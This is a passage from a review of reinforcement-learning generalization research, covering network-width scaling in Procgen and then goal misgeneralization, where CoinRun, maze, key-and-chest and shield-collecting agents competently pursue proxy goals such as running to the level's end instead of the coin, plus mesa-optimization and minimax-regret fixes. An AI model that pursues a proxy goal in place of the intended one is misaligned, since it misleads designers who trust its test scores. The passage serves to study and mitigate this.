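In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in StarPilot by giving wider networks fewer timesteps, so that every run at a given budget used the same amount of computation. They trained IMPALA networks of several widths at fixed depth, with ten repeats of each, for six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They used A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO, and rated the agents by comparing their returns on 1,024 test levels, counting the higher return on each level as a win.

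Each compute budget had a best width, because narrower networks learned too little from their extra training and wider ones did not get enough training. When the budget grew tenfold, the best network size, measured in calculations per picture, grew about 2.8 times, which corresponds to roughly 1.7 times the width and leaves 3.6 times as many timesteps. Win rate changed fairly little near the best size, however. At the largest of the six budgets, the size predicted from the smaller budgets was 31% too large, but this lowered the win rate by only about one percentage point. For a run of 10¹⁹ operations, the fitted rule gives 43 channels in the first layer, 2.7 times the standard number, and several billion timesteps of training.

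Zheng and colleagues also found that the best learning rate in StarPilot hardly changed as compute budgets and networks grew. This is consistent with OpenAI's rule of lowering the learning rate for wider networks, because the best batch size grew about 15-fold between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations. Larger batches usually need a higher learning rate, which would offset the reduction for width.

In Craftax, a procedurally generated survival game, the best network size did not grow steadily with training compute. A larger network scored higher than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lower at 3 × 10¹⁴, and higher again at 10¹⁵. The agents first learned to fight enemies and later to enter a dungeon, which gives more reward. They stopped fighting while learning to enter the dungeon, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that they could reuse the same capacity for the new skill. The smaller network then had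 no disadvantage in capacity, and it had seen more of the game for the same amount of computation.

The two scaling studies explain why wider networks score higher after the same amount of training and why this advantage levels off. Neither reports a generalization gap, so they don't show whether wider networks overfit less to a fixed set of levels.

### Why extra width might reduce overfitting

Part of the advantage in learning speed probably comes from vision. Hilton and colleagues think a large part of the challenge in Procgen is learning to identify basic visual features. A wider layer has more filters and can respond to more patterns at once. But those extra filters could just as well pick up incidental details of the training levels, so this explanation alone doesn't predict a smaller gap between training and test scores.

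Song and colleagues looked for a reason why the gap between training and test scores might shrink as networks get wider. They studied agents that rely on parts of the image that correlate with progress but have no effect on how the game works. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, agents reacted to the timer and scoreboard, and an agent could learn to do well on the training levels while seeing only the scoreboard. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA.

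To study this kind of overfitting in a case simple enough for exact calculation, they used a standard control problem in which the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, a = Ps. The agent sees the state s in two encodings. One, W_c s, is the same on every level. The other, W_θ s, is scrambled differently on each level and is ten times as long. On a single training level, the agent can combine the two in any proportion α and still act perfectly:

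$$a = \alpha P W_c^{\top}(W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^{\top}(W_\theta s) = Ps$$

The scrambling changes on a new level, so the second term produces wrong actions. Only α = 1, which ignores the scrambled encoding, works on all levels. Every α earns the same reward in training, so the agent's behavior on a new level depends on which solution training finds.

Song and colleagues then replaced the policy's single matrix with a product of several matrices. A product of matrices is also a matrix, so the larger policy can't represent any rule that the original couldn't. Yet the generalization gap shrank when they added layers, and also when they widened a two-layer policy. The combined weights also became smaller. The extra width led training to a solution that relied less on the scrambled part, an effect researchers call implicit regularization.

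The evidence is weaker for tasks that are more like games. On simulated control tasks with ten training levels each, wider networks generalized better on some, such as a swimming robot, but the results depended heavily on the task and the type of neuron. Earlier grid-world experiments by Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit, and more parameters made memorization easier. Song and colleagues also reported that wider fully connected networks generalized better on CoinRun, but they trained these networks on unlimited levels, where a better score can come from faster learning and doesn't show that a network overfits less to a small set of levels.

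They also tested memorization by showing agents only the scrambled part, so that there was nothing general to learn. In one version, Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large could not memorize 2. The networks that generalize best were the worst at memorizing, although IMPALA-Large has the most parameters. It is doubtful how far this applies to the real game, because IMPALA could memorize 100 CoinRun levels, where it reached the same 99% training score as Nature-CNN and had the same 33-point gap between training and test scores.

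### Where widening goes wrong

Widening a network does not always help. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which enlarging the dense layer after the convolutional layers lowered scores. It attributes the problem to the connection between the two, where the network flattens every channel's value at every position into one list. In the standard IMPALA network, this list has 2,048 entries, each with a separate weight for each of the dense layer's 256 outputs.

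Trumpp and colleagues found the same problem by accident, when a programming mistake removed most of the weights in this layer and the agent still played well. They then used global average pooling, which replaces the list with the average of each channel over all positions. At double width, this reduced the network from 1.44 million parameters to 409,488. They tested both designs on all 16 Procgen games with 200 easy training levels, 25 million timesteps and five repeats. The largest pooled network was four times the standard width, and the largest ordinary network was three times the standard width. The pooled network scored 17% higher on held-out levels and had 35% fewer parameters.

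At double width on the easy setting, the pooled network and the other design had similar training scores, but the pooled network did clearly better on held-out levels. Most of its advantage there therefore came from a smaller gap between training and held-out scores rather than from faster learning. On the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million timesteps, the pooled network did better on both training and held-out levels.

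Averaging discards information about where things are in the picture, which may be why it helps. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the fish in BigFish by a few pixels, the ordinary network's action probabilities changed a lot, while the pooled network's changed much less. The largest improvements came in games like BigFish, where the view is not centred on the player. In CoinRun, where the view is centred on the player, the ordinary network did better early in training on the easy setting, but its curve showed signs of overfitting. On the hard setting, the pooled network finished ahead.

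Another explanation for failed scaling is that large networks gradually lose the ability to learn. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in large, fully connected networks, more and more of the value function's neurons become inactive and gradients collapse late in training. Networks with the same number of parameters but most connections removed largely avoid this. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only shallow fully connected networks reached high returns, and performance collapsed in deeper ones as their gradients vanished. Hilton and colleagues scaled depth in Procgen without such a collapse, probably because IMPALA's residual blocks let gradients bypass layers.

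For PPO agents in Procgen, there is less evidence that inactive neurons limit wide networks' performance. Trumpp and colleagues found that the overall share of inactive neurons fell during training in both designs, although it rose in the ordinary network's second convolutional layer. They also tried restarting inactive neurons and gradually removing weights, which had both worked for other algorithms, but neither improved held-out scores at double width. The runs were short, however, and agents that train for longer might benefit more.

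## Competence and pursued goal: what a test score can show

More training levels and wider networks both raise scores on new levels. An agent that reaches the coin on 98% of new CoinRun levels can jump chasms and avoid enemies there. These skills are its competence, and an agent can use them to pursue different goals. The agent receives a reward for reaching the coin, so that is the intended goal. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading there earns about the same reward and is a proxy goal. An agent's pursued goal is the one that best describes its behaviour on levels where the two goals require different actions.

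Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent behaves competently in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. It can happen even when the reward is correct. When the reward is badly specified, an agent can score highly by doing something its designers didn't want. An agent with a misgeneralized goal, such as one that runs past a coin to the end of the level, scores badly on the same reward it was trained with.

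### Two ways to fail in a new setting

An agent can fail on an unfamiliar level because its skills break down or because it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) credit two works from 2019 with perhaps the first explicit statement of this distinction. One of them, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, is about mesa-optimization, in which a trained model is itself an optimizer with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-alignment when that objective agrees with the training objective during training but differs from it elsewhere.

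The other is Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short note that grew out of the same work. Researchers usually measure robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance in new situations. Mikulik proposed two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. More robustness is therefore not always better, because a system with the wrong objective may do less harm if it gets confused in a new situation than if it stays competent.

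Mikulik admitted that he had no obvious way to measure either axis. A reader commenting on the note suggested measuring capabilities by inferring from the system's behaviour what reward it seems to be seeking, training a new system on that reward, and counting the training steps the new system needs to do equally well.

CoinRun agents can fail because they lack competence or because they pursue an unintended goal. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with images whose contrast has been altered. When they move the coin instead, the agent still gets through the level but generally ignores the coin.

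### Agents and devices

A definition of goal misgeneralization needs some way to tell an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is flailing. Langosco and colleagues took theirs from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), which compares two ways of describing a system. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. An observer watches the path τ that the system takes and works out how probable each kind of description makes it:

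$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

R ranges over the possible goals, written as reward functions, and d ranges over the possible devices. Each η is the observer's prior weight on a goal or device. The two sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over the paths it takes there. The observer can also find which goals fit best by multiplying each goal's prior weight by the probability of the path under that goal.

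The agent description can be more probable than the device description because it covers fewer possibilities. In the grid world that Orseau and colleagues used, a device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves for each, which gives more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. There are only four goals, one for each coloured balloon. A winding path to the red balloon fits one of the four goals, but only a small fraction of the devices, if any, would produce it.

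Langosco and colleagues tried their definition on a 20 × 20 grid, where the possible goals were the squares. They scripted four kinds of path and computed both mixtures for each. The table gives negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | What the script does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Goal in its usual place; shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
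| Goal misgeneralization | Goal moved; shortest path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Goal in its usual place; random moves, unless they happen to cross a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Goal moved; shortest path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing path, the two logarithms differ by 15.9. If they are natural logarithms, the path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The capability failure is slightly more probable under the device description. The misgeneralizing and robust paths both count as goal-directed, and only the reward distinguishes them, so the definition also requires low reward.

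The definition sorts the clear cases in the table correctly, but those cases are scripted paths on a grid small enough to list every goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that sensible prior weights for goals are generally hard to choose, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In the Procgen games, they watched where trained agents went and proposed a goal that would explain their movements.

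### Requiring the capability for the intended goal

A CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin might be able to recognize a coin only beside the end wall. Or it might be unable to reach the coin, for example because it never had to jump left in training. Both cases would count as goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the agent moves purposefully but earns little reward.

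To exclude cases like these, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour in the new setting is consistent with some other goal instead.

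Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It weights cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Both times, the customer chose the only nonstop flight available, so the assistant could learn almost nothing from her choices about her preferences on cost or night flights. She likes cheap daytime flights, but the assistant happens to learn weights that favour expensive night flights, and it then books the worst flight for her. It was capable of booking the right one, because different weights would have led it to do so. It isn't capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features measures that.

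This definition covers any learning system, while the agent and device mixtures apply to reinforcement learning. It is also closer to what people worry about, which is a system that could do what they want but does something else. Its weakness is that "quickly" has no agreed threshold, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. To apply the definition to CoinRun, researchers could briefly train the agent on levels with moved coins and compare its progress with an untrained network's. If the agent soon learned to collect the coin, its earlier failure would count as goal misgeneralization.

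### Why the standard test cannot separate the two goals

In both definitions, the agent has to face a setting where the intended goal and the proxy goal come apart. The standard CoinRun test provides no such setting. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels.
2. On every level that the generator can produce, the intended goal and the proxy goal earn equal reward.
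3. The score measures reward and nothing else, and only reward tells the training algorithm which behaviour to favour.

In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far right of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin and an equally skilled agent that pursues that spot earn the same reward on every level. They therefore have the same training score, held-out score and generalization gap for any number of training levels N.

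The same premises apply to training. If OpenAI had given the reward for reaching that spot at the far right instead of for touching the coin, PPO would have received the same pictures and rewards. With the same random numbers, it would have produced a network with identical weights. Nothing in the training process therefore identifies the coin, rather than the spot, as the goal.

More training levels can't help if the generator always puts the coin at the end. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on almost 100 million such levels, and it still headed for the end when they moved the coin.

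Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state precisely what it means for a level not to separate two goals. Write R for the intended goal, R̃ for the proxy goal and V for the expected return of a policy π on a level θ. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

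A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy earns less than it could under the intended goal. A level can be non-distinguishing even if some ways of reaching the intended goal would fail at the proxy, because the concern is whether training ever discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy.

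Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward from behaviour. If the behaviour is optimal under two different rewards in every situation they observe, they can't tell which reward led to it until they find a situation where the best action differs between the two.

The skills that produce high scores on new levels are also part of what makes goal misgeneralization possible. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new setting. Training on only 100 CoinRun levels often fails to meet the first condition. Adding levels corrects this but does not remove the proxy goal. The two conditions are not sufficient, because an agent trained under both may still have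 learned to go for the coin.

### When a few levels distinguish the goals

Many generators will occasionally produce a distinguishing level. Let α be the share of such levels. If researchers draw N training levels independently, the chance of including at least one is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

Each level is non-distinguishing with probability 1 − α, so all N levels are non-distinguishing with probability (1 − α)^N. The formula gives the probability that at least one level is distinguishing, which is 1 − (1 − α)^N.

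| Training levels (N) | α = 0 | α = 0.1% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 0% | 39% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Let α be the share of levels that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. In standard CoinRun, α is zero for the proxy "go to the far right", so a training set of any size will contain no distinguishing levels. If α were 0.1%, the standard 500 training levels would probably not include one, and it would take about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including one.

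But an agent that meets a distinguishing level doesn't necessarily learn from it. A larger N makes the set more likely to include such levels, but on average they still make up a share α of it, so the agent spends no larger a share of its training on them. If α is 0.1%, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1 percentage points of its success rate. In the original experiments, agents trained on 16,000 levels already fell 2 points short of a perfect training score. The held-out test wouldn't reveal the loss either, because with 10,000 test episodes and a success rate of 98%, the sampling error is about 0.14 points.

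Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy within ε of the best possible average return. If α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, is no larger than ε, one of the policies that training might find pursues the proxy goal perfectly and does badly wherever distinguishing levels are common. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that training can end with this policy, but not how likely that is.

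The way PPO learns adds to the difficulty. A batch of 65,536 moves contains about 650 CoinRun episodes of average length. If 0.1% of episodes are on distinguishing levels, about half of all batches contain none. When a batch does contain one, running past the coin turns out worse than expected, and PPO makes those moves a little less likely, but hundreds of other episodes in the same batch make moving right more likely. And if a set of 500 levels includes only one distinguishing level, the network may memorize the right moves for it, as it does with other small sets.

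In experiments, agents needed far more than a single example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents in three grid worlds modelled on earlier tests of goal misgeneralization. They generated new levels in every round and varied α, the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, between 0.001% and 10%. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is the corner itself. Agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while 1% was enough in a game where the cheese is usually on a dish. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish game. These thresholds are specific to small symbolic grids. In a modified CoinRun, 2% was enough, and that was the smallest share Langosco and colleagues tried.

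An agent can also misgeneralize even when its training rewards distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chase it and shields protect it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training, it had earned reward for apples and never for shields, but an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in those short episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, behaved as intended.

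### Which Procgen games vary the goal

Whether a held-out score is evidence about the pursued goal depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues describe what the generator varies in each one. It usually places objects at random among the valid positions, but in several games the finish is always in the same place. The table covers six games in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching the goal. The masked score is R_min on the hard setting, the return of an agent that plays without seeing the game.

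| Game | Where the goal is | Masked score | A proxy goal that standard levels don't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Always at the far right | 5 | Go to the far right |
| Ninja | Always at the end of the level | 2 | Go to the end |
| Leaper | Always beyond the last lane | 1.5 | Keep crossing lanes |
| Maze | At a random spot | 4 | Go to the only object in the maze |
| Jumper | Varies, sometimes above or below the player | 1 | Follow the compass |
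| Heist | Behind locks, in a maze that varies | 2 | Collect every key, then take the gem |

In Maze, the proxy "go to the top-right corner" fails on most levels, so α is large for that proxy. An agent that headed for a fixed place would score badly on both training and held-out levels. Unlike CoinRun's curve, Maze's curve therefore tests whether agents pursue a fixed location. Langosco and colleagues had to change the game, putting the cheese in the same corner of every training maze, before agents learned to go there.

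When the goal's position varies, an agent can't score well by heading for a fixed location, but it could still rely on another proxy. Jumper puts the carrot in different places, but an on-screen compass shows the direction and distance to it. An agent that follows the compass and ignores carrots would score just as well. In Maze, cheese is the only thing to find, so the score can't show whether the agent responds to its shape, to its colour or to anything that isn't wall.

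Some games test more of the intended goal. In FruitBot, about half the objects are fruit, and the penalty for collecting any other object is larger than the reward for a fruit, so an agent has to tell them apart. In Plunder, the generator chooses which ships are enemies, and a target in the corner of the screen shows their colour. An agent that always fired at the same kind of ship would hit friendly ships on many levels.

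The masked scores show how much reward an agent can earn without seeing the goal, which in CoinRun is half the maximum. The agent needs sight to earn most of the rest, but it could be using sight only to avoid chasms, saws and enemies. A skilled agent that saw everything except the coin could still earn close to the maximum of 10. Normalized returns don't correct for this, because they subtract the score of a blind agent, not that of a sighted agent that ignores the coin.

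The same caution applies to Maze, though less strongly. A blind agent finds the cheese often enough to score 4, and a sighted agent that explored systematically would find it more often, even if it didn't respond to seeing it. A held-out score only slightly above 4 would therefore be weak evidence that an agent pursues the cheese, but a score near 10 would be strong evidence unless the agent had time to search most of each maze.

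### Whether such agents have goals at all

One might object that these networks have no goals, since the standard agent reacts to one frame at a time and has no built-in planning. On this view, "it pursues the right-hand end" is only a figurative way of saying that it presses right.

Neither definition assumes that a model has an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one, and Shah and colleagues say so explicitly. Both groups build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Whether this is worth doing depends on how well it predicts. Orseau and colleagues give three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics does better. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "heat when it is too cold"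 and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

A CoinRun agent lies somewhere between the thermostat and AlphaGo. The simple rule "press right" doesn't predict when the agent will jump or wait for an enemy to pass, but the goal "get to the right-hand end alive" does. The goal also predicts what the agent will do if someone moves the coin. Because that prediction can be wrong, the claim that the agent pursues this goal has content even if the network contains nothing like a wish.

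The objection is stronger against naming one particular goal, because several goals can fit the same behaviour, even on levels with a moved coin. An agent would pass the coin whether its goal was to go right or to go to the tall wall at the end, and Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to choose between the two. Shah and colleagues accept that many goals may be consistent with a system's behaviour, and that the set of consistent goals depends on the setting.

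### Equal reward and ease of learning

An agent may be more likely to learn one goal than the other even if both earn the same reward. Training algorithms and networks have inductive biases, which make some solutions more likely than others that fit the training data equally well. Someone might therefore trust a CoinRun agent to pursue the coin because a bright, distinctive object seems easy to learn.

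The identification argument is compatible with such biases. It concerns what the score adds to whatever one already believed, and Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{end} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{coin})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{end})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}$$

"Coin" and "end" stand for the two goals an agent might pursue. If agents with either goal become equally skilled, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the score does not change the odds. If agents with one goal learn faster, the score could shift the odds a little, but one would have to know which goal speeds up learning and by how much.

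Known inductive biases give little reason to expect an agent to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. Both conditions seem to hold in CoinRun. The coin is out of sight for most of a typical level, so the agent has to learn to move right anyway. By the time the coin appears, moving right is nearly always enough to reach it, so recognizing the coin would add almost nothing to the agent's reward. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and Shah and colleagues point out that their account can't predict in advance which goal an agent will learn. The learned goal may also depend on the network, including its width. Testing this requires levels where going for the coin and going for the end earn different rewards.

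## Tests that move the goal: which training levels change what the agent pursues

Langosco and colleagues tested which goal CoinRun agents pursue by training them with the coin in its usual place beside the end wall, then moving it to a random place the character could reach. The agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still jumping chasms and dodging enemies on the way.

A shortage of training levels can't explain this. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, using PPO and the IMPALA network on the hard setting. In the original CoinRun experiments, the gap between training and held-out scores fell below one point at 8,000 levels, and in the Procgen games it closed by about 10,000. These agents had at least ten times as many levels as the earlier results suggest they needed.

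Changing a small share of the levels had a much larger effect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. When the share was 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test. Larger shares reduced the misses further.

Those 2,000 levels added little reward for going for the coin. If an agent that runs for the end touches about half of the moved coins by accident, learning to go for the coin raises its average success rate in training by only about one percentage point. PPO still produced this improvement. Each batch contained roughly 13 episodes with a moved coin, so almost every batch had at least one. Going for the coin also works on the other 98% of levels, so nothing in training discouraged it.

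### Accidental coins

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin often lies on its route, so the number of coins an agent collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents reached the end without getting the coin, and compared this with the rate for a policy that ignores the coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline. Seeing the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat, although they generally ran past it.

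Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with the same numbers of levels and timesteps. On 50,000 levels with moved coins, their agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

The sampling error with 50,000 levels is about 0.3 points, so the choice of test levels can't explain the difference of 3.63 points. But the difference doesn't show that the agent was going for the coin. The script can't avoid enemies or chasms, so it must die before reaching many of the coins. If it got as far as the coin on 70% of levels and touched it on 79% of those, it would score 55%. If a skilled agent got that far on 95% of levels and touched the coin on only 62% of those, it would score 59%. The skilled agent would score higher even though it touched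 a smaller share of the coins it passed.

Armstrong and colleagues also think the agent's lead may come entirely from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. They watched it pass coins and keep moving right. On one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Another agent in the same study collected 71.70% of the coins after further training, so a much higher score was possible.

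A better baseline is the same agent on the same levels with the coin made invisible, because then only the sight of the coin differs. Shah and colleagues made this comparison in a replication that used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, and they averaged the results over ten training runs. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they collected almost all their coins by accident. This is a stronger result than Langosco and colleagues' baseline suggests for their agents, but the two studies differ in algorithm, network and coin placement, and it isn't clear which accounts for the difference.

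### How far the goal has to move

Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of the level. These agents then went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where no coin had appeared in training. The possible positions were 10% of the level's length apart, so the coin was probably away from the very end in about two thirds of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in as few as 2% of training levels, but spread the moved coins over the whole level. In CoinRun, agents can therefore learn to go for the coin when moved coins are common but confined to a narrow range of positions, or rare but spread widely.

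Varying the training levels was less effective in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

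This is surprising judging only by the share of distinguishing levels. If size 4 means a square of four by four positions, the cheese is away from the corner in about 15 out of 16 training mazes. An agent that went to the exact corner and stayed there would get very little reward, but one that heads for the general area and then takes the cheese succeeds in every training maze. Enlarging the region slightly therefore rules out the exact corner as a proxy but not the area around it. A small change to the training levels may only replace one workable proxy with a slightly broader one.

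Differences in what the agents see may explain why CoinRun agents generalized from a narrow range and maze agents did not. A CoinRun agent sees only the character's surroundings, so a coin four fifths of the way along the level looks much like a coin in the middle. Procgen's Maze shows the whole maze at once, so a network can easily tell the corner area from the rest. Neither study tested this explanation.

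Moving the goal also doesn't stop an agent from learning a proxy that moves with it. In another version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the line blocked the way to the gem. Location couldn't serve as a proxy, but the line's colour and shape had always appeared together in training. The agent's choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to pursue lines, and the training levels gave no evidence of whether they did.

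### Goals that were only a means

The end wall accompanies the coin but doesn't help an agent get it. In other games, agents came to pursue something that had helped them get the reward in training. Langosco and colleagues turned Heist into a game with keys and chests, following a proposal by Matthew Barnett. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

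On the test levels, agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent started trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the episode while chests stayed closed.

The detours alone are weak evidence that agents learned to pursue keys for their own sake. A spare key does no harm, and with a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%, so an agent could make such detours out of slight inefficiency. Chasing the displayed keys is stronger evidence, because the agent gives up chests it could have opened. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to pursue keys partly because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests.

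Monster Gridworld shows more clearly which change in training matters. Agents trained on short episodes in this environment kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Shah and colleagues placed five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 × 14 grid. An agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both monster and shield. Each remaining monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so an agent can't rely on outrunning them. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while monsters remain.

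All agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, which meant at least 120 million episodes for agents with 25-step episodes and at least 30 million for agents with 100-step episodes. The 100-step agents learned the intended behaviour and the 25-step agents did not, so the length of the episodes mattered more than their number. Once the monsters were gone, the 100-step agents picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Their results were almost the same as those of agents trained on the full 200 steps.

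The agents with 25-step episodes still ate apples, though fewer than the other agents did, so shields were not their only goal. Shah and colleagues place their behaviour in the middle of a range between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields. Goal misgeneralization can therefore be partial, and a single label such as "pursues shields" describes only part of what these agents did.

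### Choosing levels by regret

If a few distinguishing levels can change what an agent pursues, one might try to find those levels and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by looking for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible expected return on a level and the agent's own:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

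In their game, the cheese is usually in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there. If the cheese is ten steps away in another direction and the mouse waits in the corner, the best possible return on the intended goal is about 0.99 and the mouse gets 0, so its regret is about 0.99. Searching for high regret therefore turns up levels where the cheese has moved, and nobody has to specify that the corner is a proxy.

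Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so losses on rare levels hardly count. Minimax-regret training instead tries to make the agent's highest regret on any level as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

On this measure, a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of about 0.99, however rare the moved cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret gets a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and an agent within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level, including the rare ones.

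The guarantee is weaker for a game like CoinRun. An agent that sees only its surroundings can't play every level perfectly, because two levels may look the same at first but require different moves. Some regret is then unavoidable, and there may be more of it on the worst levels than on the levels where people will use the agent. Once training has reduced regret on the worst levels to the unavoidable amount, reducing it further on other levels doesn't improve the training objective. The bound is therefore looser by the difference between the unavoidable regret on the worst levels and that on the levels where people will use the agent.

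Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions of the idea. The first, a variant of prioritized level replay, samples new levels from the training generator, has the agent play them to estimate its regret, and stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. The agent learns only from play on stored levels. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting place, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret, so one distinguishing level can produce many more.

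In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner, and some succeeded with less. Ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, computed with a shortest-path algorithm. It then worked in all three of their games at every positive share they tried, down to 0.001%.

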